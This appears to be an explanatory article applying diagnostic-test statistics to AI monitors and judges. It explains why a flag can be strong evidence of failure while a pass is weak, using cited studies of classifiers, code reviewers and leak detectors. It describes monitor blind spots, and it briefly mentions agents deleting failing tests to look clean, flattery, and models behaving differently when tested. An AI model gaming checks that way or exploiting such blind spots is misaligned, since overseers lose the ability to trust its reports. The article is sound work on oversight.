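# When an AI monitor finds failures better than it confirms success: what follows for escalation and deployment

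## What a flag and a pass each tell you

An AI monitor examines an AI system's output or behaviour and reports whether it looks like a failure. The monitor can be a second AI model, a trained classifier, a suite of automated tests or a person reading the work. Depending on the job, a failure may be a wrong answer, broken code or an action the user never authorised. A flag is the monitor's report that a case looks like a failure, and a case that isn't flagged passes.

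Such checks are now common. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code, its coding agent, for most subscribers. A classifier now blocks commands that look dangerous, where previously a person had to approve each one (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). At OpenAI, an AI reviewer reads every proposed code change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues tuned this reviewer to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss somewhat more bugs (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). They also warn that teams may take a clean review as proof that the code is safe.

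With many AI monitors, a flag is strong evidence of failure, but a pass is weak evidence that the work is sound. Positive and negative results from a medical screening test can differ in the same way, and medicine has worked for decades on how much to trust each one. We can use a few of its measures to state the difference precisely for monitors, treating a flag as the positive result and a failure as the disease.

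### The four outcomes

If an AI agent attempts 10,000 coding tasks and fails at 1,000 of them, the base rate, which is the share of all tasks that fail, is 10%. A monitor then examines every task and either flags it or lets it pass. Since each task either failed or succeeded, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Failures | Sound cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 180 (false alarms) | 780 |
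| Passed | 400 (misses) | 8,820 | 9,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Two rates describe the monitor, one for each column:

- Sensitivity = flagged failures ÷ all failures = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%
- Specificity = passed sound cases ÷ all sound cases = 8,820 ÷ 9,000 = 98%

Machine learning researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and often report the false alarm rate (2% here) instead of specificity. Measuring either rate requires knowing which cases really failed, so the table depends on a second, more trustworthy check of the same cases. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, calls this check the reference standard. The older name, "gold standard", suggests a certainty that such checks do not always have.

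A person who receives a flag wants to know how likely the case is to be a failure, and neither rate gives that probability. Sensitivity is the share of failures that are flagged, but the recipient needs the share of flagged cases that are failures. Trevethan compares confusing the two to arguing that an animal with four legs is probably a dog because dogs are likely to have four legs.

### What a result means in use

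The rows of the table show how likely failure is after a flag and after a pass. Of the 780 flagged cases, 600 are failures, or 77%. Of the 9,220 passed cases, 400 are failures, or 4.3%. Doctors call the first figure the positive predictive value, and machine-learning papers call it "precision". The negative predictive value is 100% minus the second figure, or 95.7%. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, also prefer to give the risk that remains after a negative result, because physicians tend to think in terms of the presence of disease. Since both figures then count failures, readers can compare them with the 10% base rate to see how much a flag or a pass changes the chance of failure.

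With b for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, all as fractions, the general formulas are:

- Failure rate among flagged cases = b × Se ÷ [b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)]
- Failure rate among passed cases = b × (1 − Se) ÷ [b × (1 − Se) + (1 − b) × Sp]

Both formulas mix the monitor's own performance with the base rate. Odds separate the two. The odds of failure are the number of failures for each sound case, and in the example they start at 1,000 to 9,000, or 1 to 9. Among flagged cases they are 600 to 180, or 30 to 9. The flag has multiplied the odds by 30, and that factor is its likelihood ratio. A pass has a likelihood ratio of its own:

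- Likelihood ratio of a flag = Se ÷ (1 − Sp) = 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30
- Likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − Se) ÷ Sp = 0.40 ÷ 0.98 = 0.41
- Odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The last line is Bayes's theorem in the form that *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives for medical tests. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 30 to 9 are 3.33, so the probability is 3.33 ÷ 4.33, or 77%, as before.

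For short, these are the flag ratio and the pass ratio. A ratio of one means the result is equally common among failures and sound cases, so it carries no information. By the customary bands cited in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019), a ratio above 10 is strong evidence that a condition is present, one below 0.1 is strong evidence that it is absent, and one between 0.2 and 0.5 is weak evidence that it is absent. By that standard, the example monitor's flag is strong evidence of failure, and its pass is weak evidence that the case is sound.

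Published error rates allow the same calculation for a monitor in real use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the Claude Code classifier that let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. Those rates give a flag ratio of about 200 and a pass ratio of 0.17. The classifier works in two stages, and the second re-examines only what the first has flagged. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and has a false alarm rate of 8.5%, which gives a flag ratio of 11 and a pass ratio of 0.07. Adding the second stage made a flag much stronger evidence of danger, but made a pass noticeably weaker evidence of safety. The pass ratio of 0.17 is rough because it is based on about nine misses.

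### Strong flags and weak passes

If the two rates of the monitor in the example were swapped, its sensitivity would be 98% and its specificity 60%. On the same 10,000 tasks, it would catch 980 of the 1,000 failures but also flag 3,600 sound cases.

| | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 98% | Sensitivity 98%, specificity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags raised | 780 | 4,580 |
| Failure rate among flagged cases | 77% | 21% |
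| Failure rate among passed cases | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Flag ratio | 30 | 2.5 |
| Pass ratio | 0.41 | 0.03 |

With the rates swapped, nearly four in five flags are false alarms, but a pass cuts the odds of failure to a thirtieth of what they were. Silveira and colleagues make the same comparison with two medical tests, starting from an even chance of disease. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, a positive result raises the probability of disease to 97.6%, and a negative result lowers it to 16.9%. With those rates swapped, a positive result raises it to 83.1%, and a negative result lowers it to 2.4%.

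A single summary score can hide this difference. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.58 for both coding monitors, so it gives no reason to prefer either, although they suit opposite purposes.

A monitor is defined here as better at detecting failure than at certifying success when its flag ratio is large and its pass ratio is near one. Distance from one is measured as a factor. In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 30, while a pass divides them by only 2.4.

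The monitor in the running example is usually right when it flags a failure, but it misses two failures in every five. Designers may choose this profile, as Trębacz and colleagues did, or the task may impose it. Calling such a monitor "good at detecting failure" can wrongly suggest that it misses few failures. That would be high sensitivity, which makes a pass reassuring provided that specificity is not very low.

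Specificity cannot exceed one, so the pass ratio cannot be lower than the share of failures the monitor misses. If a monitor misses 40% of failures, at least 40% of the original odds of failure remain after a pass, however few false alarms it raises. Similarly, the flag ratio cannot exceed one divided by the false alarm rate, so it is at most 50 when specificity is 98%.

The floor on the pass ratio is useful when nobody knows the false alarm rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A tester's approval therefore left at least 86% of the original odds of danger, and a pass from the classifier left at least 11%. The testers may have been less careful than developers on real projects, because they were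 working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake.

### SpPIn and SnNOut

David Sackett and others argued that doctors need not calculate likelihood ratios when a test is highly specific or highly sensitive. Medical teachers summarize this advice in two mnemonics. SpPIn means that when a highly specific test is positive, it rules the diagnosis in, so doctors treat the diagnosis as established. SnNOut means that when a highly sensitive test is negative, it rules the diagnosis out, so doctors treat it as excluded.

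The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford puts the threshold for SpPIn at a specificity of "say, over 95%". Its worked example of SnNOut is a study of 189 people in which all 43 with high pressure inside the skull had lost the pulsation in their retinal veins, a sensitivity of 100%. On that evidence, a doctor who sees the veins pulsate can exclude high pressure.

For the monitor in the running example, the shortcut leads to the right conclusions. With a specificity of 98%, a flag is strong evidence of a failure, and with a sensitivity of 60%, a pass does not rule one out. In other cases the shortcut misleads. In *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”*, Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004) re-examined the studies behind several tests that websites and a textbook had recommended under these rules. Their central objection is that each rule takes only one of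 the two error rates into account.

One website listed the clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease as a SnNOut test because their sensitivity was 93%. Their specificity was only 23%, so the pass ratio was 0.07 ÷ 0.23, or 0.3, and a patient with a negative result still had a 25% chance of having the disease. SpPIn can fail just as badly. Silveira and colleagues report that the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test for prostate cancer has a specificity of 99.7% at a cut-off of 10.1 nanograms per millilitre, well above the 95% threshold. But its sensitivity is 0.9%, so the flag ratio is only 3. If the chance of cancer is 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 75% and a negative result lowers it to 49.8%.

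A strong flag therefore requires high specificity, but high specificity isn't enough to guarantee one. The same is true of a strong pass and high sensitivity. The rules also leave out the base rate. A third heart sound is a sign of heart failure with a specificity of 99% and, in the study that Pewsner and colleagues examined, a flag ratio of 18. In general practice, where 16% of the patients had heart failure, hearing the sound raised the probability to 77%. In a cardiology clinic where half the patients have heart failure, it would raise the probability to 95%.

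Critics disagree about whether to keep the rules. Baeyens and colleagues want clinicians to avoid both. Trevethan would keep them for tests with extremely high sensitivity or specificity, and Pewsner and colleagues still find the concept helpful once someone has appraised the underlying studies and calculated the likelihood ratios. Whoever runs an AI monitor can largely avoid this dispute, because the full calculation takes only one line if they have estimates of both error rates.

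### What changes when failures are rare

Suppose the agent improves and now fails 1% of its tasks, while the monitor keeps the same two rates. Of 10,000 tasks, 100 fail. The monitor flags 60 of these and misses 40. It also flags 198 sound cases and passes 9,702. The table compares this with the original example and with a batch of hard tasks, half of which fail.

| Base rate | Failure rate among flagged cases | Sound cases before the monitor looks | Sound cases among those that pass |
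|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 77% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 97% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

The flag ratio is 30 in every row, but at a base rate of 1%, three flags in four are false alarms. Sound cases are so much more common than failures that wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the failures. Even an excellent test has this problem. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, someone who tests positive has a 13.7% chance of being infected. Among people who inject drugs in Brazil, 23.1% of whom carry the virus, the chance is 95.2%.

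Test sets for AI monitors often contain far more failures than real use does, which makes a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of the 165 agent runs in the test set had failed, and 97% or more of the detector's flags were correct. At one setting, the detector caught 63% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs. At those rates, 25% of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar drop for tools that look for made-up references in AI-written text. When 1–2% of references are made up, even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each made-up reference it catches. The tools rank in the same order whatever the share of made-up references, so a benchmark can still show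 which one to pick.

Recalibrating a monitor can make its flags more reliable even if failures remain rare. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), AI judges checking an educational AI system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. After the team recalibrated the judges, 43 of 88 flags were real failures.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay constant as the base rate changes, which is only roughly true. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. Specificity also depends on how closely the sound cases resemble failures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. With attacks in 2% of runs, 11.7% of its flags were correct when the other runs were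 all ordinary, and 3.9% were correct when the other runs were all hard to tell from attacks. If developers remove the obvious failures first as an agent improves, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, which would lower the monitor's sensitivity.

Rare failures have the opposite effect on a pass, making it look more informative than it is. At a base rate of 1%, 99.6% of passed cases are sound, only 0.6 percentage points more than the 99.0% of all cases that are sound. A monitor that never flagged anything would pass every case, so 99.0% of its passes would be sound. Its accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, would also be 99.0%, higher than the real monitor's 97.6%.

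A high negative predictive value therefore does not prove that a pass is informative. Trevethan lists a test for carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist, that has a negative predictive value of 96%. Its sensitivity is 5% and its specificity is 98%, so its pass ratio is 0.97. The published figures imply that about 96% of the people in the study did not have the condition to begin with.

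## Why failure can be easier to show than success

A monitor's flags can be strong evidence of failure while its passes are only weak evidence of success, as with the coding monitor in the last section. This can happen because the monitor needs a lot of evidence before it flags, which is a setting the operator can change. It can also happen because some failures look exactly like sound work, in which case no setting will make a pass reassuring.

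### One defect is enough

A monitor needs to find only one defect to show failure, but it has to rule out every possible defect to show success. A program, for example, is correct only if it gives the right output for every input it may receive, so one wrong output proves that it is broken. Likewise, one false step invalidates a mathematical proof, and one forbidden command makes an agent's whole session a failure.

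The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of an exception for functions with a small, finite set of inputs, which can all be tested. Most tasks that people give to AI agents have too many possible inputs for that.

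A proof can pass many checks and still contain an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI checking system, OSVerify, that found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake.

A flag can also name the defect, which gives the next reviewer something specific to examine, whereas anyone who doubts a pass has to search the whole work again. In OSVerify, for example, one part searches a solution for possible errors, and another decides whether each one is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if it confirms even one serious error.

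A flag still does not prove failure, because the reported defect may not be real or may not matter. More checks also create more chances of a false alarm. If a monitor runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly reports a defect in 1% of sound cases, it will flag about 18% of sound work (1 − 0.99²⁰). The monitor therefore needs to filter out imaginary defects before its flags become strong evidence.

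The value of a pass depends on how much of the work the monitor could have found faults in. Suppose a test suite runs seven of a program's ten functions and catches every bug in those seven. If every broken program has one bug, equally likely to be in any function, 30% of broken programs will pass, with test reports identical to those of correct programs.

Researchers also use "verification asymmetry" for a separate idea, that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, as *Variation in Verification* (2025) explains. Even when a task is much easier to check than to do, the check can still be better at finding failures than at confirming success.

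### When success has a certificate

For some tasks, success is easy to show because the answer comes with a short piece of evidence that settles the question. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls this evidence a certificate. If an AI system reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives the factors 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms it. The checker doesn't need to trust the system or know how it found the factors.

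Sometimes both possible answers have certificates. McConnell and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring proves that they can, and a closed loop with an odd number of links proves that they can't, because two colours can't alternate all the way around such a loop. A monitor that receives one of these certificates with every answer can confirm a correct answer as firmly as it can reject a wrong one.

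Certificates exist even for some claims about every possible alternative, such as the claim that a plan is the best available. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair. It can make at most four items in total and at most two tables. An AI system proposes two tables and two chairs, which earns 10. With x tables and y chairs, the limits are:

- x + y ≤ 4
- x ≤ 2

Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10. The left-hand side is the workshop's earnings, so no plan can earn more than 10, and the proposed plan is optimal. The multipliers 2 and 1 are called a dual solution. This is a linear programming problem, and McConnell and colleagues show that the same check works for all such problems. Proving that suitable multipliers always exist when there is a best plan takes more work, but a checker that already has the multipliers doesn't need that proof.

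A machine-checked proof is the most general certificate. The author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every step. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that this check covers the proof of a statement, but a language model may have written the statement and decided which cases it covers. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. If the formal statement includes only the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof passes without showing that the program sorts the list.

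Whether success or failure is easier to show depends on the claim. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* discusses logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. Giving one choice of values that makes a formula true is enough to show that such a choice exists. Showing that none exists may require a very long proof. An AI system's claim to have found such a choice is therefore easy to confirm, while a claim that none exists is easier to refute than to confirm, because a single working choice refutes it.

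The same distinction applies to agents. A working attack proves success if the agent's task is to find a security hole in a program, but it proves failure if the task is to write a program with no security holes. Usually no short proof of success exists for the second task. People who run monitors mostly want to know that an agent did nothing forbidden, that its code has no serious bugs or that its report leaves out nothing important, and these claims are also usually easier to disprove than to prove.

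### Scores, thresholds and discrimination

Without a certificate, a monitor has to weigh imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory describes this process. Each case gets a score, and a higher score means more evidence of trouble. Failures tend to score higher than sound cases, but the two ranges overlap. The monitor flags every case that scores above a threshold. If a judge model answers only "accept" or "reject", the operator can still get a score by running it many times on the same case and counting the votes to reject.

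The theory separates how well the scores distinguish failures from sound work, which is the monitor's discrimination, from how much evidence the monitor needs before it flags, which is its criterion. Both come from the hit rate H, another name for sensitivity, and the false alarm rate FA. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

- Discrimination: d' = z(H) − z(FA)
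- Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.02) is −2.05. If both groups of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, d' is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the monitor is biased against flagging. Many authors call d' "sensitivity", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.

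The last section compared a monitor that had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% with one that had the two rates swapped. For the original monitor, d' is 0.25 + 2.05, which comes to 2.31 when the terms aren't rounded first, and c is 0.90. For the swapped one, d' is also 2.31, but c is −0.90. The two monitors are equally good at telling failures from sound work and differ only in their threshold for flagging a failure. The table adds a third monitor with the same d' and a neutral criterion.

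| Criterion c | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flag ratio | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | 2% | 30 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| −0.90 | 98% | 40% | 2.5 | 0.03 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses, raises false alarms and leaves d' at 2.31. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The three rows of the table are three points on one curve. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve, while improving its discrimination raises the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound case. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

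Nie and colleagues found that taking more votes from the same judge model made the estimate of each score more precise, but at a fixed false alarm rate the share of bad solutions caught eventually stopped rising. Giving the model specific errors to assess made a larger difference. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, the area under the curve was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors.

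A criterion can also shift unintentionally. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied how much detail the models saw about how an assistant had reached each recommendation, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Without labels, the models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they saw no detail and 60% when they saw the most. At every level of detail they caught about 99% or more of the bad recommendations, and d' stayed between 2.3 and 2.7.

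Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% with detailed accounts, mostly because the models became more suspicious rather than worse at the task. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models, where it persisted with labelled reviews. Small changes in discrimination could have gone unnoticed, because d', the measure of discrimination, is hard to estimate precisely when models catch almost every error.

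Dong and colleagues deliberately shifted the criterion models use to decide whether to take an action, such as calling a tool. They adjusted the models' internal activations to make them more likely to act, then trained each model to imitate its adjusted copy. In four models, this shifted the criterion with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose in models that had acted too rarely and fell in those that had already acted too often.

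If a monitor's passes are weak evidence only because its criterion is strict, the operator can strengthen them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. When the scores for sound work and for failures follow normal curves with the same spread, there is no limit to how reassuring a low score can be. With a d' of 2.31, a score one standard deviation below the average for sound work cuts the odds of failure by a factor of about 140. Many monitors do not meet the condition of normal curves with equal spread, and it commonly fails in two ways.

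### Failures that look like sound work

Suppose that a share h of failures produces exactly the same distribution of scores as sound work. This is the hidden share. In the example of the test suite that runs seven functions out of ten, h is 0.3. Let f₀(x) be how common score x is among sound cases, and g(x) how common it is among the failures that are not hidden. Among all failures, the score is then this common:

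- f₁(x) = h × f₀(x) + (1 − h) × g(x)

Dividing by f₀(x) gives the likelihood ratio of the score:

- Likelihood ratio of x = h + (1 − h) × g(x) ÷ f₀(x)

The last term cannot be negative, so the ratio cannot be lower than h. With h = 0.3, even the cleanest possible score cuts the odds of failure by a factor of 3.3 at most. If 10% of tasks fail, no result from this monitor can lower the probability of failure below 3.2%. Flags have no corresponding limit, so a score that is common among the visible failures and very rare among sound cases can have a likelihood ratio in the hundreds.

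An operator might respond by lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging. In the best case, the monitor already catches every visible failure without any false alarms, which gives it a sensitivity of 70%. The remaining 30% of failures are hidden and have the same scores as sound cases, so a threshold low enough to catch some of them flags the same share of sound cases. If that share is F, sensitivity is 0.7 + 0.3 × F. A sensitivity of 95% requires F to be 0.25 ÷ 0.3, which means flagging 83% of sound cases.

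The table shows what happens with 10,000 tasks, of which 1,000 fail.

| Sensitivity | Share of sound work flagged | Tasks flagged | Failures that pass | Failure rate among passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 700 | 300 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 33% | 3,800 | 200 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 67% | 6,900 | 100 | 3.2% |
| 95% | 83% | 8,450 | 50 | 3.2% |

Fewer failures pass as the threshold falls, but only because fewer tasks pass overall. The failure rate among tasks that pass stays the same, and the pass ratio is 0.3 in every row. Choosing the extra tasks for review at random would work equally well. A team with enough reviewers may still want the extra reviews, but the high sensitivity would not be a reason to trust the remaining passes more.

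Extra information can reduce the hidden share, but a lower threshold cannot. In the test suite example, running the other three functions would eliminate it. Omissions are a likely source of hidden cases because there is nothing on the page to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), language models detected 30–68% of omissions in chains of reasoning, compared with 70–94% of contradictions. These figures do not measure h directly, since a monitor can miss an omission that a more careful reader would spot.

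### What a single run cannot reveal

A monitor that sees only one run of a system cannot detect some failures. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies an AI service that holds data for many customers and might show one customer's details to another. If a user asks for the delivery address on file and the assistant gives a plausible one, the transcript looks the same whether the address belongs to that user or to someone else.

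Detecting this failure requires comparing two runs. The service has leaked if changing another customer's data changes the answer, and not otherwise. Computer scientists call properties like this 2-safety hyperproperties, because it takes two runs to reveal a violation. Flattery is another such failure, because the model's verdict changes with the user's stated opinion. So is behaving differently when a model believes it is being tested.

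Xu's paper puts a limit on how well any monitor can do with one run. The limit applies to balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between transcripts of failures and transcripts of sound runs. To find this distance, take any set of possible transcripts and compare how likely a failure and a sound run are to produce one of them. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce identical distributions of transcripts, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. The limit is:

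- Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

The transcripts that a monitor flags are one such set, so its sensitivity minus its false alarm rate cannot exceed TV. Balanced accuracy is ½ plus half of that difference. If a share h of failures produces the same transcripts as sound runs, TV is at most 1 − h. With h = 0.3, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 85%, which the monitor in the first row of the table above achieves. The bound combines both kinds of error, so it does not determine whether flags or passes will be the weaker evidence.

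To test monitors when TV is zero, Xu created 40 kinds of personal record, each with four interchangeable values. Xu randomly chose which value belonged to the user and which to another customer. Language models then judged whether each response was safe to release. In some conditions, they also received a rule to compare two runs and block the response if the stated value differed.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
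|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, after imagining a second run |
| A second run that was actually executed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking the models to imagine the second run did not help. They usually repeated the value they had already seen, so their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Even when the models had the right information, they often failed to use it until the rule specified what to compare.

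The models also rarely reported that they lacked the evidence to decide. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify a case, they did so 12.6% of the time. One small model instead approved 98% of the leaks. A pass from such a monitor does not even show that it had enough evidence to decide.

Running the system twice requires choosing what to compare. When the second run differed only in whose data was nearby, comparing just the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean responses because the wording varied from run to run. On flattery, the method's scores ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the model.

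The models in this study, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current models. When the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, they averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Newer models may do much better on such cases. But no model can exceed 50% when TV is zero, because nothing in the single transcript distinguishes a leak from a correct answer.

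### Failures that vary more than sound work

A low score can lose its value as evidence of success even if no group of failures is completely hidden. Sound work may be fairly uniform, while failures range from blatant to unusually clean-looking. For example, an agent that deletes failing tests may produce a tidier test report than one that did the work honestly.

Suppose that scores for sound work follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for failures follow one with an average of m and a standard deviation of s, where s is greater than 1. Dividing the second curve by the first and taking the logarithm gives:

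- ln(likelihood ratio of x) = −ln s + x² ÷ 2 − (x − m)² ÷ (2s²)

Because s is greater than 1, the x² term outweighs the one subtracted from it when x is far from zero in either direction. The ratio therefore has a lowest point, at x = −m ÷ (s² − 1). Putting that score back into the formula gives the lowest possible ratio:

- Lowest likelihood ratio = exp(−ln s − m² ÷ [2(s² − 1)])

For m = 1.5 and s = 2, the lowest ratio is 0.34, at a score of −0.5, so no single score can cut the odds of failure by more than a factor of 2.9. There is no limit on how much a high score can raise those odds.

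| Score | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 34 | 680 |

A score of −3 is evidence of failure, because scores that far from the average are more common among failures than among sound cases. Lowering the threshold for flagging can therefore make a pass weaker evidence of success. The pass ratio is best, at 0.44, when the threshold is 0.35. Lowering the threshold to −1 raises the false alarm rate from 36% to 84% and worsens the pass ratio to 0.67. At −1.5, a pass provides no information about whether a case is sound.

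This matters more when m is small compared with the difference in spread. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating how doctors read medical images, divides the difference between the two averages by the difference between the two standard deviations. It treats a result below 2 as a sign of a noticeably misshapen ROC curve and cites earlier work in which about 4 was typical. The example above is extreme, with a value of 1.5. With m = 4 and s = 2, the value is 4, the lowest ratio is 0.035, and low scores are very reassuring.

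It also matters which group is more spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this for three small language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each answer's score was the average log-probability that the model gave to its words. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves, plotting z(H) against z(FA) for many thresholds gives a roughly straight line, and the slope shows which group is more spread out.

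The slope was below one in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. Because Cacioli's study treats a correct answer as the thing to detect, these slopes mean that correct answers had the wider spread, the opposite of the case derived above. Cacioli suggests that models know some correct answers very well and others only barely, while wrong answers are guesses that get middling scores.

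If correct work varies more than failures, the limit applies to flags instead. With the two spreads in the example swapped, no score could multiply the odds of failure by more than 2.9, but a high-confidence answer could be very strong evidence of success. A monitor based on such a score would be better at confirming success than at detecting failure.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on this finding. When Cacioli fitted the two curves directly, the estimated spreads often disagreed with the slopes, and for one model they implied the opposite. The scores may therefore not follow normal curves. A manual check showed that the automatic marking had counted about 30% of correct answers as wrong, which blurs the difference between the correct and incorrect groups. The study also measured models' confidence in their own answers, which may behave differently from a separate monitor's scores.

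An operator can make the same plot for any monitor that gives scores, using cases whose true outcome is known. When failures are the target, a slope below one suggests that failures are the more varied group and that low scores may have limited value. A slope above one suggests the reverse. The operator can also count how many known failures score as low as the cleanest sound work. This second check is useful because it does not assume that either group's scores follow a normal curve.

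## What tests of AI monitors and judges have found

AI monitors differ in whether their approvals or their flags are stronger evidence. Many judge models approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Other monitors reject so much sound work that a flag is weak evidence of a problem, although a pass can be very reassuring. The same model can err in either direction, depending on the task.

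Papers on checking answers usually treat the acceptance of a correct answer as the "true positive". When a flag of failure is the positive result instead, their figures convert as follows:

- True positive rate (correct answers accepted) = specificity
- True negative rate (wrong answers rejected) = sensitivity
- False positive rate (wrong answers accepted) = share of failures missed
- False negative rate (correct answers rejected) = false alarm rate

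### Judges that approve almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 language models as judges of programming feedback. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether its own and the other models' comments were valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

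Approval from such a judge barely separates valid work from invalid work, because the judge approves most of both. It may still seem good at confirming success, because it recognises nearly all valid work. With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96%, the flag ratio is 6.3 and the pass ratio is 0.78. If 7.5% of comments are invalid, a rejection raises the chance that a comment is invalid to 34%, while an approval lowers it only to 6.0%.

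The lenient judge is therefore an extreme case of strong flags and weak passes. Its rare rejections are often wrong, because invalid comments are rare, but the operator still learns much more from them than from its approvals. Overall accuracy hides the problem. At these rates the judge is right 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. Its flag ratio was 3.3 and its pass ratio 0.55, so its approvals were stronger evidence than the typical judge's and its rejections weaker. Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 judges did. This raised sensitivity to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5% and a pass ratio of 0.72, so an approval was still weak evidence that a comment was valid.

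More recent judges also often accept failed runs as successes. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers. Most accepted nearly all successful runs but also many failed ones, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter. The best judges were about equally good at recognising successes and failures. Accepting an unfinished task as a success accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for every judge.

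*LemmaBench* (2026) measured how often an AI judge was right to accept proofs in research mathematics. Human experts confirmed 67–83% of the proofs the judge had accepted, so the other 17–33% were failures. In a separate test, the judge assessed each proof step by step and accepted it only if every step was correct. Under this stricter method, the judge tended to reject proofs over small imprecisions that mathematicians would ignore.

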